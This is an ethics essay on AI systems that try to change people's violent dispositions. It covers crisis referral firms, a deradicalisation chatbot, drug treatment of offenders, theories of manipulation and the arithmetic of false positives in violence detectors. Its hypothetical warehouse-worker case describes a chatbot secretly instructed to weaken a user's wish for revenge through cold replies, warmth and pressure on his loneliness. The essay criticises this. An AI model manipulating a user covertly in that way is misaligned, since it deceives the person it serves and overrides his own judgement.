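# Should AI systems alter people's dispositions to prevent harm to others?

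## What it means to change a person's dispositions, and why the question now arises for AI

Most ways of protecting people from someone dangerous, such as locked doors, guards and the threat of prison, leave that person's dispositions unchanged. Another way is to change the dispositions themselves, so that the person no longer wants to do harm, or feels less of an urge to. States have tried this on offenders with drugs, surgery and compulsory therapy. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which hold long private conversations with their users, now give companies and governments a new way to attempt it, and when, if ever, they should do so is an open question.

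### A chatbot for users who show extremist tendencies

In April 2026 Reuters reported on a plan of this kind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired ThroughLine, a small New Zealand company, to connect users in crisis with help. When an AI system detects signs of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder, it routes the user to ThroughLine, which finds a nearby human-run service from a network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. The founder, Elliot Taylor, a former youth worker, would like ThroughLine to cover violent extremism too. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism*, a later version of the Reuters story, people who show violent extremist tendencies on AI platforms "could be directed in the future" to deradicalisation support from humans and chatbots. The first version, published by Reuters on 2 April, used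 the wording "will be directed", but the weaker wording fits better because Taylor had no timeframe for a release.

Taylor expected to combine a chatbot trained to respond to people who show signs of extremism with referrals to offline mental health services. The technology was in testing. ThroughLine was also in talks with the Christchurch Call, an initiative against extremist content online that the leaders of New Zealand and France started after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in 2019. Taylor had not decided what follow-up there would be or whether the tool would alert the authorities to dangerous users. He said only that the decision would take into account the risk of provoking someone to escalate. The intended audience was also a little unclear. Galen Lamphere-Englund, a counterterrorism adviser representing the Christchurch Call, hoped to offer the product to gaming forum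 moderators, parents and caregivers, whose own tendencies are not the concern.

No launch had been reported by early December 2026. ThroughLine advertises an AI "conversational guide" on its sales page for platforms, *For Trust & Safety Teams*, that assesses the type of harm and the level of risk, including in coded language. The page names suicide, eating disorders, sexual assault and scams among 24 crisis topics but does not mention extremism.

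How much the plan would add to the modest service now offered depends on what the chatbot is for. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes local helplines that a distressed user can reach with one click, and Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* says that the company does not send users' conversations to the helplines. Someone who receives a phone number has the same wishes as before and can ignore it. A chatbot that kept an angry person talking until a counsellor picked up would do little more than this. A chatbot that tried to loosen the person's attachment to a violent cause would be trying to change the person, which is what the word "deradicalisation" suggests. Taylor's public remarks are consistent with either purpose.

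Companies have reasons to do more than close an account. In February 2026 the Canadian government threatened to intervene after OpenAI revealed that it had banned the Tumbler Ridge school shooter without telling the authorities. Taylor worries that when a chatbot ends a conversation in which someone has disclosed a crisis, nobody else learns of it and the person may still have no support. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) add in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, that a banned user can move to another model. They recommend independently evaluated pilots in which chatbots, under human supervision, help prevention services with narrow tasks such as de-escalation and triage.

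Their evidence also suggests that chatbots already do some of this without being asked. The team coded about 1,800 responses from ten chatbots to antisemitic, misogynist and anti-migrant prompts. Among the mainstream systems, the most common response was an "intervention", a reply that challenged or redirected the harmful framing, although about one reply in 30 carried a high risk of feeding radicalisation. Analysts wrote the prompts, so the study cannot show how the replies would affect people who would write such prompts sincerely.

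### Dispositions, values and neurointerventions

A disposition is a lasting tendency to want, feel or do certain things. A short-tempered driver is short-tempered even when asleep, because having a short temper means being likely to get angry if another car cuts in. Dispositions of this sort have a trigger and a response. If someone is ready to use violence when insulted, the insult is the trigger and the urge to strike is the response, whether or not they act on it.

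Changing a person can be distinguished fairly clearly from other ways of preventing harm. Suppose a man hits people when they mock him in bars. The bars can block him by refusing to let him in. A judge can deter him by warning that the next assault means prison, if he believes it. A probation officer can monitor him with an ankle tag, and a prison can confine him. Under all of these he may want what he wanted before, and once the ban is lifted or the tag removed, he will still feel the urge to hit the next stranger who laughs at him. If he finishes a course and finds that mockery no longer makes him want to hit anyone, his disposition has changed.

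Some measures are hard to classify. Years in prison can harden or soften a person without anyone intending it. A drug that lowers sexual desire may work only while the person takes it, just as a barrier works only while it is in place. But the drug still counts as a measure that changes the person, because it acts on the desire itself and not on the surroundings. The same categories apply to AI systems. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a weapon blocks the user, as does a company that closes the user's account. If the company reports the user to the police, the user may then be watched or confined. If it designs a conversation to make the user stop wanting revenge, it is trying to change a disposition.

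Value change is a change in what a person cares about, as distinct from a change in factual belief or in behaviour alone. Suppose three friends give up beef. Anna has learned that it is bad for the heart, so her beliefs have changed, but she wants a long life as much as she did before. Ben's canteen has stopped serving it, so only his behaviour has changed. Chloe has come to care about what happens to cattle, and she is the only one whose values have changed.

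The difference matters because it affects how much a system has to change in a person. A man who plans to attack an official for stealing an election may drop the plan once he learns that the election wasn't stolen. His values haven't changed, and he is still ready to attack an official who does steal one. Much of what AI can do may be limited to changing beliefs in this way. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), conversations with a chatbot weakened people's belief in new conspiracy theories, which leaves open whether their values changed. A disposition can also change while values stay the same. The man in the bar may learn to walk out when he feels his temper rising, and still think that an insult deserves a punch.

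A neurointervention is a drug, an operation or a form of stimulation that acts directly on the brain, used here to make offending less likely. Ordinary medicine uses the same means. Common antidepressants, for example, can reduce sexual desire. This is a side effect for a patient being treated for low mood, but doctors have sometimes given the same drugs to sex offenders in order to produce it. *Biological Interventions for Crime Prevention*, a survey by Chew, Douglas and Faber, covers this use along with medication for attention deficit disorder and electrical and magnetic stimulation of the brain.

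### Why offenders are the natural comparison

States have long claimed the authority to change offenders for the safety of others, usually through social and psychological means such as rehabilitation programmes. But Chew and colleagues recount that during the twentieth century Denmark, Germany, Norway and several other European countries reintroduced surgical castration for sex offenders, and that the US state of Oregon later required some sex offenders leaving prison to take a drug that lowers sexual drive.

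When a state treats an offender to prevent another crime, the main beneficiary is a possible victim, and the offender may neither gain from the change nor want it. This differs from ordinary medicine, in which doctors treat patients for their own good. The case of an AI company trying to talk a user out of violence is comparable, because the main beneficiary is again a possible victim. The treatment of offenders also has a record of outcomes, court rulings and abuses going back decades, while there is very little such evidence for AI.

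The comparison is limited partly because AI works mostly through conversation. A hormone injection lowers testosterone whatever the recipient thinks of it, whereas a user can argue with a chatbot, doubt it or close the window. AI will often be the gentler means for this reason, but conversation can also influence people in ways they don't notice, so the advantage depends on how the system tries to influence them.

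The other difference is reach. The state imposes treatment on an offender after a court has convicted them, whereas an AI system can reach millions of people who have done nothing wrong. Moonshot's *Somewhere Trusted to Turn* describes New Zealand's first nationwide online programme for preventing violence. Between 31 March and 31 December 2025, the programme displayed offers of support 2.7 million times to people who were looking at harmful content or were worried about someone they knew. A little over 7,000 visits followed, fewer than three for every thousand offers. Almost everyone ignored the offers, and they could do so without consequence, but people can't decline a change in a chatbot's manner if they aren't told about it.

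One recent deployment used conversation to try to change people's dispositions, but on a small scale. In 2025, 52 former members of Islamic State and two Southeast Asian jihadist groups, all in rehabilitation programmes in Indonesia and the Philippines, got access to a chatbot named Aldous through WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. Mythos Labs designed it to address the psychological and emotional causes of their radicalisation. Champion (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Disengagement, and Terrorism Prevention*, reports that the participants knew the programme's administrators would see everything they wrote, and that 80% chose to talk to it anyway. After three months, 61% showed lower risk levels and none showed higher ones.

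Those figures are hard to interpret. They come from the company's internal data, and Champion mentions no comparison group. Aldous also generates the risk assessments that practitioners use, so the same tool may have been used both to treat people and to measure the results. Waiting for new crimes would not quickly show whether the chatbot works either. Of 629 people convicted of terrorism in the United States between 2001 and 2020, 20 offended again, and none of their new offences involved terrorism. At that rate, we would expect one or two new offences of any kind among 52 people who had never spoken to a chatbot.

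### Two hypothetical cases

In the flagged-user case, a 26-year-old man has lost his job at a warehouse and blames his former supervisor. For eleven weeks he has talked to a general-purpose chatbot most nights, at first about job applications. Lately he has written that the supervisor humiliated him in front of the whole shift and that people like that only learn one way. He has asked when the staff car park empties and how long the police take to reach that part of town. He has not threatened anyone or broken any law. An automated classifier flags the conversation. An employee reads some excerpts, judges an attack possible but not imminent, and decides against calling the police.

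That night the provider changes the chatbot's hidden instructions so that it keeps its name and friendly tone but tries to weaken his wish for revenge. It brings up the sister he mentioned in the third week. It asks what he would like his life to look like at thirty. Its replies go flat whenever he returns to the supervisor and are warm the rest of the time. Nobody tells him about this, although the terms of service say the company may take steps to keep people safe. After five weeks he has stopped mentioning the supervisor. The provider cannot find out whether he would ever have attacked the supervisor.

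ThroughLine has described nothing so secretive, since users see a referral. But the situation that starts the case is realistic enough. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* starts from the fact that users may reveal violent plans to an AI system in private, at a stage when they have threatened nobody publicly and have not clearly broken the law. It proposes referral to the authorities, after human review, for threats that are credible, specific and imminent. It leaves concerning but not clearly illegal material, which includes the warehouse case, to the provider's discretion. People who work on these questions also disagree about where the danger begins. Mackenzie Rice of the Christchurch Call Foundation, whose team tested 11 chatbots for radicalisation risk, told Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, that the team let a majority of its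 human judges decide what counted as a failure because risk thresholds are so contested at this early stage.

In the parole case, a 34-year-old man with a nine-year-old daughter is serving nine years for stabbing a stranger who insulted him outside a bar. He has two earlier convictions for assaults that began the same way. After five years, the parole board offers to release him eighteen months before his ordinary release date if he completes a six-month programme. If he declines, he stays until that date and loses nothing else.

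The programme consists of three one-hour sessions a week with a chatbot on a tablet. A prison psychologist tells him beforehand that it is meant to make him care less about being feared and feel less injured by insults. The chatbot takes him through the three attacks, plays men who provoke him, asks what he thinks he would have lost by walking away, and disputes his answers. He can argue back. The staff and the board may read every transcript. He can stop whenever he likes, but he then loses the early date.

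Unlike the warehouse worker, the prisoner knows what the programme is meant to do to him, and a court has established what he did. But he is offered earlier release, which makes it hard to say how freely he agrees. The Aldous participants were in a similar position, except that Champion mentions no such offer.

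## What would be changed, and by what route

Anyone who has to approve such an AI system first needs to know what it would change in a person. A programme for the prisoner in the parole case could correct his beliefs, so that he less often mistakes a stranger's laugh for an insult, or it could change his anger, his self-control or his wish to be feared.

The ethicists Focquaert and Schermer (2015) add in *Moral Enhancement* that some changes make people less dangerous without making them more moral. A drug that made psychopaths more fearful might lead them to commit fewer crimes, but they would not better understand why those crimes are wrong. Focquaert and Schermer call this behaviour control and think it can be defensible, but they keep the term "moral enhancement" for changes that leave the person responsive to moral reasons. Reducing impulsiveness in someone who already knows right from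 wrong would qualify, because that person could then act on that knowledge.

### Five routes

A reason-giving route changes a person by offering considerations they can weigh and reject, while a bypassing route changes them without engaging their own weighing of reasons. Many real methods do some of both, so it helps to ask what the person can notice, resist and reverse.

Argument and information come closest to pure reason-giving. If a chatbot tells the warehouse worker that his supervisor had no say in the dismissal, the worker can see what it is doing, ask for evidence and disagree. If the claim proves false, he can go back to his earlier view. But even open information can move people before they have weighed it. The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz, in a comment to which Focquaert and Schermer replied, imagines a state that screens a film about refugees nationwide and changes many viewers'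 opinions on immigration. The viewers know they are watching a film but don't fully control how it makes them feel.

Therapy and practice depend on the person's own effort. Focquaert and Schermer describe a woman whose anger is being treated with cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that trains people to change habits of thought. Partway through, she may find that she likes staying out of trouble, or that she misses being spontaneous. Because the process is slow and needs her cooperation, she can quit, or keep some of the changes and reject others. But Bublitz points out that nobody can undo psychotherapy afterwards, and a man who has learned over six months to shrug off insults can't simply decide to find them unbearable again.

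Incentives are usually easy to notice, and people can refuse them knowing the consequences. One example is early release from prison. Another, used by the legal scholar John Danaher in *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement*, is the Pavlok, a wearable device that gives its owner electric shocks to help break a habit. The effect of an incentive may end with the reward or outlast it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak. A prisoner who joins a programme only to get out early may therefore come to care about the programme itself.

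The flagged-user case involves covert persuasion. The warehouse worker may notice that the chatbot is dull on some evenings, but he can't resist an aim he doesn't know about. If he wanted his old opinions back a year later, he wouldn't know which of his thoughts to re-examine. Persuasion can also be exploitative without being covert. A chatbot that tells a lonely user it will be hurt if he keeps talking about revenge hides very little from him, but it pressures him by making it unpleasant for him to disagree.

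Drugs and brain stimulation work whether or not they convince the person of anything. Pugh and Douglas explain in *Neurointerventions as Criminal Rehabilitation* that courts have mostly used drugs that reduce addictive cravings or sexual desire, while researchers have been studying drugs that affect aggression and impulsiveness. People can often tell that a drug is affecting them, but not always. Focquaert and Schermer describe a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who became euphoric after surgeons implanted an electrode to stimulate his brain. He bought several houses on mortgages, spent much of his savings on clothes and parties, and crashed new cars. While the stimulator was on, he denied that anything about him had changed. When it was off, his movement problems returned and he admitted that his judgement had been impaired.

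His doctors could reverse the change by turning off the stimulator, which Bublitz notes takes minutes. The stimulator's effect was therefore much easier to reverse than that of a course of therapy, but much harder for the patient himself to judge. An approver should ask separately how easily a change can be noticed, resisted and reversed, and who has the power to reverse it.

### Whether the route matters in itself

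Philosophers disagree about whether bypassing a person's reasoning is wrong in itself or only because of what it tends to cause. Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel take the first view. In "Crimes Against Minds" they proposed a legal right to mental self-determination. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right*, quote them as including "freedom from mental manipulations" in this right. It is close to what other writers call mental integrity, a person's claim that others not alter his or her mind without consent. Bublitz and Merkel argue that direct interventions, such as drugs, are more suspect than indirect ones, such as conversation, because direct interventions bypass a person's psychological capacities and so produce states of mind that the person controls less and that reflect less of who the person is.

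Focquaert and Schermer agree that the means matter, but they distinguish between means by how much effort the patient must make. Deep brain stimulation is at one end of their scale because it works without any effort by the patient. Cognitive behavioural therapy is at the other end because it fails if the patient doesn't try. Neurofeedback, in which people watch a display of their own brain activity and practise changing it, is in between. The less a person has to do, the fewer chances they have to reflect on the change and withdraw. They would still allow passive methods with safeguards, including informed consent, counselling before and after, and a warning that other people may notice changes that the patient does not.

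Bublitz doubts that effort is the right test. Someone watching a film makes almost none, while someone who has taken LSD may work hard to make sense of the experience. He thinks control matters instead, and he redefines an indirect intervention as one that works through the senses. People can look away from a screen or argue with a speaker, but they have no comparable way to resist a chemical or a magnetic field. On this view, a patient who adjusts his own brain stimulator keeps his autonomy, and the problem arises when somebody else adjusts it without his consent. Focquaert and Schermer accepted in their reply that control matters morally.

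The main opponent of all these distinctions is the philosopher Neil Levy. According to his parity principle, the means of changing someone's mind are morally irrelevant, and what matters is how the change affects the person. Heinrichs (2017), in *Against Strong Ethical Parity*, quotes two versions. The strong version is based on the idea that the mind extends into a person's surroundings, so changing the tools someone thinks with is, other things being equal, morally on a par with changing the brain. The standard illustration is Otto, a man with a poor memory who writes in a notebook what other people would remember. The weak version does not depend on this idea about the mind, and treats changes to the surroundings as on a par with changes to the brain only to the extent that our reasons for objecting to changes in the brain also apply to changes in the surroundings.

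Heinrichs objects that the strong version assumes everything that contributes to thinking deserves equal protection. One can at least doubt that taking Otto's notebook is as bad as destroying the part of his brain that remembers to use it. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (DeMarco and Ford, 2014) also rejects the strong version and substantially modifies the weak one.

It matters little for AI whether the strong version is right, because we can ask whether a chatbot affects a user as a drug would without believing that the chatbot is part of his mind.

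Levy's own test case compares two ways of making someone more individualistic. According to Practical Ethics' *Cognitive Enhancement*, a report of one of his talks, he argued that the person has the same level of control whether they read the complete works of Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest, or have their brain operated on overnight. The report objects that someone reading Rand can decide halfway through that individualism is wrong, which a sleeping patient can't do. But a reader of the report pointed out that the parity principle compares only cases in which other things are equal, and this difference means they aren't.

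Both sides object to influence that takes away a person's control, but they disagree about influence that bypasses a person's reasoning without reducing their control.

### A drug for self-control and a conversation that exploits loneliness

Suppose a prisoner has long thought his attacks stupid, but loses his temper before he can stop himself. Pugh and Douglas imagine a drug that weakens only the most extreme violent impulses in an offender who dislikes and rejects them. Such a drug would act directly on the prisoner's brain and require no effort from him, yet it would leave him better able to do what he already thinks he should do.

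Levy's principle supports giving him the drug if it is safe. Bublitz could agree, since he allows that a passive method can increase a person's control, and so could Focquaert and Schermer if the prisoner gave informed consent. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* is stricter, holding that biomedical methods that aim to change moral emotions undermine self-determination even with consent, because they bypass reasoning and make the person a "passive recipient". That seems implausible for this drug, which leaves the prisoner's opinions unchanged and makes it easier for him to act on them. Another objection is that good conduct has less moral worth when it is produced directly than when it is produced by deliberation. In *Enhancing moral conformity and enhancing moral worth*, Thomas Douglas argues that three attempts to show this all fail.

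Now suppose the prison puts the same drug in his tea without telling him. Levy can explain part of what is wrong with this, because a man who doesn't know about a drug can't decide to stop taking it. But suppose he finds out after a month, is free to stop, and chooses to continue. The prison still seems to have wronged him during that month, and the drug's effects alone don't easily explain why.

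In the conversation that exploits loneliness, the warehouse worker has nobody else to talk to at night, and the chatbot tells him that it finds it hard to stay close to someone so full of hate. The influence is indirect by Bublitz's definition, because it reaches him through his senses, and active by Focquaert and Schermer's, because he takes part by typing for hours. By both tests it is less worrying than the drug, but it looks worse. He drops his plan because he is afraid of losing his only company, and he has learned no reason to reject revenge. If he later met someone who enjoyed his anger, he might well take up the plan again.

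Levy's principle does better here because it focuses on the conversation's effect on the man, which is to make him more dependent and less able to leave. Levy also thinks that indirect influences currently threaten people's autonomy far more often, and more deeply, than direct ones do. Danaher similarly argues that algorithms that prompt and nudge people are more likely to bypass conscious moral reasoning than technologies that work inside the brain. He presents this as a bet based on current trends, and his examples are mostly apps. A chatbot can also give reasons and respond to the answers, so the argument applies to some conversations much more than to others.

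Bublitz gives a partial answer. He says that people have more control over sensory influences they are aware of than over those they are not. This would count against the flat replies in the flagged-user case, but not against an open appeal to loneliness, which the user can see.

Since neither the point of entry nor the amount of effort sorts the two cases correctly, it is better to ask whether the change works through the person's own weighing of reasons. The answer doesn't settle whether the change is acceptable, since the self-control drug bypasses his reasoning and still seems fine if he takes it knowingly. But bypassing his reasoning removes the protection his own judgement would have given, so whether the change is acceptable depends more on his knowledge and agreement.

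### Ammann's account of legitimate value change

Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays about AI, offers a test for the whole process by which values change. Its central claim is that AI systems should neither cause value change illegitimately nor prevent legitimate value change. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how a change comes about, whatever the new value is. When people's values change, so does the standard by which they judge the change, and Ammann's approach avoids the unclear question of whether the old standard or the new one should decide.

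Ammann illustrates the idea with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by it but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts, and gradually comes to appreciate it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and psychoactive drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no view about jazz until a recommender system (software that chooses what to show each user) shows Finley a stream of videos about it, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed.

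All three end up with the same harmless taste, so any difference between them must lie in the process. Ammann looks at how far each person determined the process and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel had a lot of control in both respects and Elsa had little, even if she chose to attend the first meetings. Finley falls in between. Nobody forced the videos on Finley, but Finley wasn't looking for them, and the company's commercial interests shaped what the software recommended. Ammann accepts that some cases are unclear and offers the account as a starting point.

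The flagged-user case does badly by this standard. The warehouse worker opened the chatbot himself, just as Elsa chose to go to her first meeting, but he can't redirect a process he knows nothing about. The parole programme does better because the prisoner knows its purpose and can argue back. He can also stop, but he would lose eighteen months of freedom, so the parole board controls what he loses by using his power to correct the process.

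One objection is that a person can freely choose a process that later cannot be stopped. A heroin user may ask for an injection that blocks the drug's effects for a month because he expects to change his mind on a bad night. This meets Ammann's condition that he determine the process himself, but he has chosen to give up the other condition, the ability to correct it. It seems right to let him make this choice if the commitment is short and he understands it. It would be much riskier to let an AI provider assume that a user would have chosen the same thing if asked.

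Ammann concedes that insisting on legitimacy would generally rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful. Schaefer's *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement* offers a reason to accept this restriction, arguing that large programmes of direct moral enhancement suppress dissent. Schaefer would rather improve how people reason. The same worry applies to chatbots, because a company that gave millions of users' chatbots the same hidden moral aim could reduce disagreement without touching anyone's brain.

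### A numerical limit on influence

Ammann's test doesn't say how much change is too much. Kanwal and Tran propose a limit. They treat the alignment of AI, usually understood as making systems do what people want, as partly a matter of controlling how systems change what people want. One of their constraints compares a person's preferences under the AI system with the preferences the person would have had under some alternative. In simplified notation, the gap between the two is

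$$\Delta_t=d\big(m_t(\pi),\,m_t(\pi_0)\big)$$

Here $t$ is a point in time, such as a week. The policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the system decides what to do, and $\pi_0$ is the baseline policy used for comparison. The same policy could lead to many different conversations, so $m_t(\pi)$ stands for the person's preferences at time $t$, averaged over all the courses the interaction might take under $\pi$, and $m_t(\pi_0)$ is the same average under the baseline. The function $d$ measures the distance between the two averages, and $\Delta_t$ is the resulting gap. A policy is acceptable only if

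$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_t\le B\quad\text{and}\quad\Delta_t\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{for every }t,$$

where $T$ is the last point in time, $B$ is the total influence allowed, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap allowed at any one time.

Suppose we could measure the warehouse worker's wish for revenge on a scale from 0 to 1. The provider's secret programme lowers it from 0.80 to 0.40 in four weeks. Let $B = 1$ and $\delta_{\max} = 0.20$. The table compares the programme with three invented baselines.

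| | Week 0 | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Largest gap | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret programme | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | – | – |
| Baseline: ordinary chatbot | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Baseline: human counsellor | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Baseline: chatbot that flatters his anger | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.50 |

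The programme stays within the total limit but exceeds the weekly limit in weeks 3 and 4 when compared with the ordinary chatbot. It passes both tests easily when compared with the counsellor, and fails both when compared with the flattering chatbot. The programme therefore looks less acceptable the worse the alternative would have been for the supervisor, because the formula measures the size of a change but not its direction.

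In Kanwal and Tran's formula, $\delta_{\max}$ limits the distance from the baseline, although they describe it as a limit on the speed of change. A sudden drop of 0.20 in the first week could therefore pass, while a slower decline could fail later. The formula also adds any lasting change to the total again every week, so a steady gap of just 0.05 would exhaust a budget of 1 in 20 weeks, even though such a programme aims for lasting change. And because the formula compares averages, a chatbot that was equally likely to raise or lower his wish for revenge by 0.30 would show no gap.

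This constraint also doesn't depend on how the change is made. Kanwal and Tran have a separate constraint against increasing people's factual errors, which would count against lying to the worker. But it wouldn't count against a chatbot responding coldly whenever he mentioned his supervisor, since coldness isn't a false statement.

Most depends on who picks the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. They suggest minimal intervention for some settings and a human tutor for education, but concede that a baseline of no intervention is insufficient when a person's existing preferences involve violence, as they do here. If the provider chooses, it can pick the counsellor as the baseline and approve its own programme. Someone independent should choose, before seeing the results. Even then, nobody can observe what this man would have wanted had the chatbot left him alone. The provider could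 estimate an average by leaving some flagged users alone at random, but it would have to explain that decision if one of them attacked someone.

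## Who would be selected, and how often wrongly

Changing the motives of someone who was never going to hurt anyone protects nobody. How often an AI system would do this depends on how its operator selects people. The operator could select people convicted of harming someone, people who have announced that they intend to harm someone, or people who merely seem likely to.

### What each group has done

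A convicted person has given others the most reason to interfere with him. In the parole case, the man had a chance to contest the charge, and a court found that he stabbed a stranger. Many philosophers think such wrongdoing makes a person liable, meaning he loses some of his protection against harm or interference. But a conviction is for a past act, and many convicted people never offend again.

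A threat frightens its target and is often a crime in itself, even before any attack. It is also evidence of intent from the person who knows it best. Some attackers reveal their plans to chatbots. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, a 16-year-old in Finland spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with one before stabbing three classmates in May 2025. Such cases don't show how many people write similar things because they are angry or working on a novel, and never attack anyone.

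People in the predicted group may have done nothing. They are selected because they resemble past attackers in their age, friends or turns of phrase, and it is hard to defend oneself against selection on that basis. The warehouse worker is between the last two groups. He hasn't announced an attack, but he did ask when the staff car park empties, and we learn more about him from that question than from his age or his lost job.

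### The arithmetic of rare violence

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has 1,000,000 users and that 10 of them will commit serious violence in the coming year. A detector catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, which is still about 1,000 harmless people. Of the about 1,009 people flagged, fewer than 1 in 100 are dangerous.

In general, the share of flagged people who are dangerous is

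$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+f\,(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the base rate (how common the predicted harm is in the group being screened), $s$ is the share of dangerous people the detector catches, and $f$ is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless people it wrongly flags. Here $p$ is 0.00001, $s$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0.001, which gives 0.009. When $p$ is this small, almost everything depends on $f$.

Suppose the provider puts all 1,009 people through a programme that halves the risk of an attack. On average, the programme prevents 4.5 attacks, or one for about every 224 people it alters. Of those 224, about 222 would never have attacked anyone, and one of the other two still attacks after the programme.

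If the same programme treated 1,000 convicted people, 10% of whom would otherwise reoffend, it would prevent 50 offences, or one for every 20 people treated. Even here, 18 of those 20 would not have reoffended without it. But the ratio is about eleven times better than in the previous example, and the programme needs no detector because the courts have already identified a group in which the harm is common. This comparison ignores the severity of the harm. Preventing a massacre matters more than preventing a bar fight, which could justify treating more people for each massacre prevented.

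The result for the chatbot moves almost in step with the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | Harmless people flagged | Dangerous people flagged | Share of flagged people who are dangerous | People treated per attack prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 1,112 | 2,224 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 1 in 112 | 224 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 1 in 12 | 24 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | about 1 in 2 | 4 |

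The detector would do as well as the programme for convicted people only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless user in 12,000. A provider can usually lower the false-positive rate by requiring stronger evidence before flagging anyone, but the detector then misses more attackers. If it caught only 3 of the 10 attackers at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the provider would treat 69 people for each attack prevented.

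Whoever decides whether to approve a detector should ask what period its error rate covers. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless users each month, and different people each time, it will wrongly flag about 12,000 out of every million in a year.

### How well existing tools predict

Probation services have long used statistical tools to predict reoffending. The usual measure of their accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who goes on to reoffend had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1.

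OxRec, a tool developed at Oxford University, uses characteristics such as age, sex and drug misuse to estimate how likely someone is to commit any new offence, or a violent one, within two years. The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an investigation of algorithms in probation, gives OxRec's AUC as 0.75 in the original Swedish study and 0.68 in a Dutch validation. STATIC-99R, a tool for men who have committed sexual offences, had an AUC of 0.74 in the Netherlands, on data from 1995 to 2002.

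A tool with an AUC of 0.68 is useful for deciding who gets a scarce place on a course, but it is much too weak to predict what any one person will do. Suppose that, among the same 1,000 convicted people, the scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. If the tool flags the highest-scoring fifth of the 900 non-reoffenders, it also catches about 43 of the 100 reoffenders. The share of people who would reoffend rises from 10% in the whole group to 19% among those flagged. A programme for the flagged people alone would treat about 10 people per offence prevented instead of 20, but it would miss 57 reoffenders.

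On the same assumption, the imaginary chatbot detector has an AUC of about 0.999. A detector with OxRec's Swedish score of 0.75 would have to flag about 63% of harmless users, or some 630,000 people, to catch nine of the ten attackers. A chatbot may have better evidence than a probation officer, since some users describe what they are planning. But the evidence would have to be far better for the illustration to be realistic, so a real provider would probably do worse than the figure of 224 suggests.

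Risk labels can hide how uncertain the predictions are. On OxRec, a risk of violent reoffending counts as "high" from 30% upwards, so someone with that label may have a 70% chance of not reoffending violently. For STATIC-99R, "high" starts at 19.6%, and the probation software shows staff only the label.

### What went wrong in the Netherlands

The inspectorate also found that the Dutch probation service had never used OxRec correctly since introducing it in 2018. The software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, and one of the weights for drug problems was wrong. It also scored everyone as if they had no serious mental illness. The model was based on data about Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but the service applied it to Dutch suspects who had not been convicted.

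The inspectorate ran the calculation with and without the faults for every possible combination of answers. For general reoffending, the faults changed the risk category in about 21% of cases, and the category was too low about twice as often as too high. For violent reoffending, they changed it in about 6%. The inspectorate's press release, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), gives the figure as "approximately a quarter", which seems to be a loose rounding of the 21%. These numbers compare the faulty tool with the tool as its developers intended it, which would also have been wrong about many people, so they are not false-positive rates. The inspectorate did not check how many real people were put in the wrong category or what happened to them as a result.

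Staff used OxRec about 43,500 times a year, which gave them many chances to notice a problem. Their final judgement matched the tool's in 78% of cases, but the software showed them its result just before asking for theirs, and a training podcast told them that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. The 78% figure therefore doesn't show how often they would have disagreed if they hadn't seen the score.

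Mistakes may also affect some people more than others. OxRec uses neighbourhood and income, which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers likely stand-ins for race or nationality. The service had done nothing to measure or prevent discrimination since a law professor raised the problem in 2020. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) describes how a wrongly high score can lead to closer surveillance, which produces more records that seem to confirm the score.

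The probation service has since paused OxRec and intends to bring it back after repairs. A chatbot provider could make the same mistakes, and outsiders would have a harder time discovering them. Even though OxRec's formula was public, an inspectorate took seven years to find that the software didn't follow it.

### Detecting violent intent in conversations

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a two-stage process. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag conversations, and trained staff then read them in context, because software may miss intent or nuance. OpenAI gives no figures for how many conversations it flags, how many of those turn out to be harmless, or how many dangerous users it misses. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can do the calculation above for ChatGPT.

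Human review could help a great deal. If reviewers dismissed nine in ten of the 1,000 false alarms and kept eight of the nine real attackers, 108 people would remain, and the provider would treat 27 people for each attack prevented. But reviewers may not be this accurate. They see only conversations that the software has already flagged as suspicious, and the Dutch staff show how easily people may accept a machine's result.

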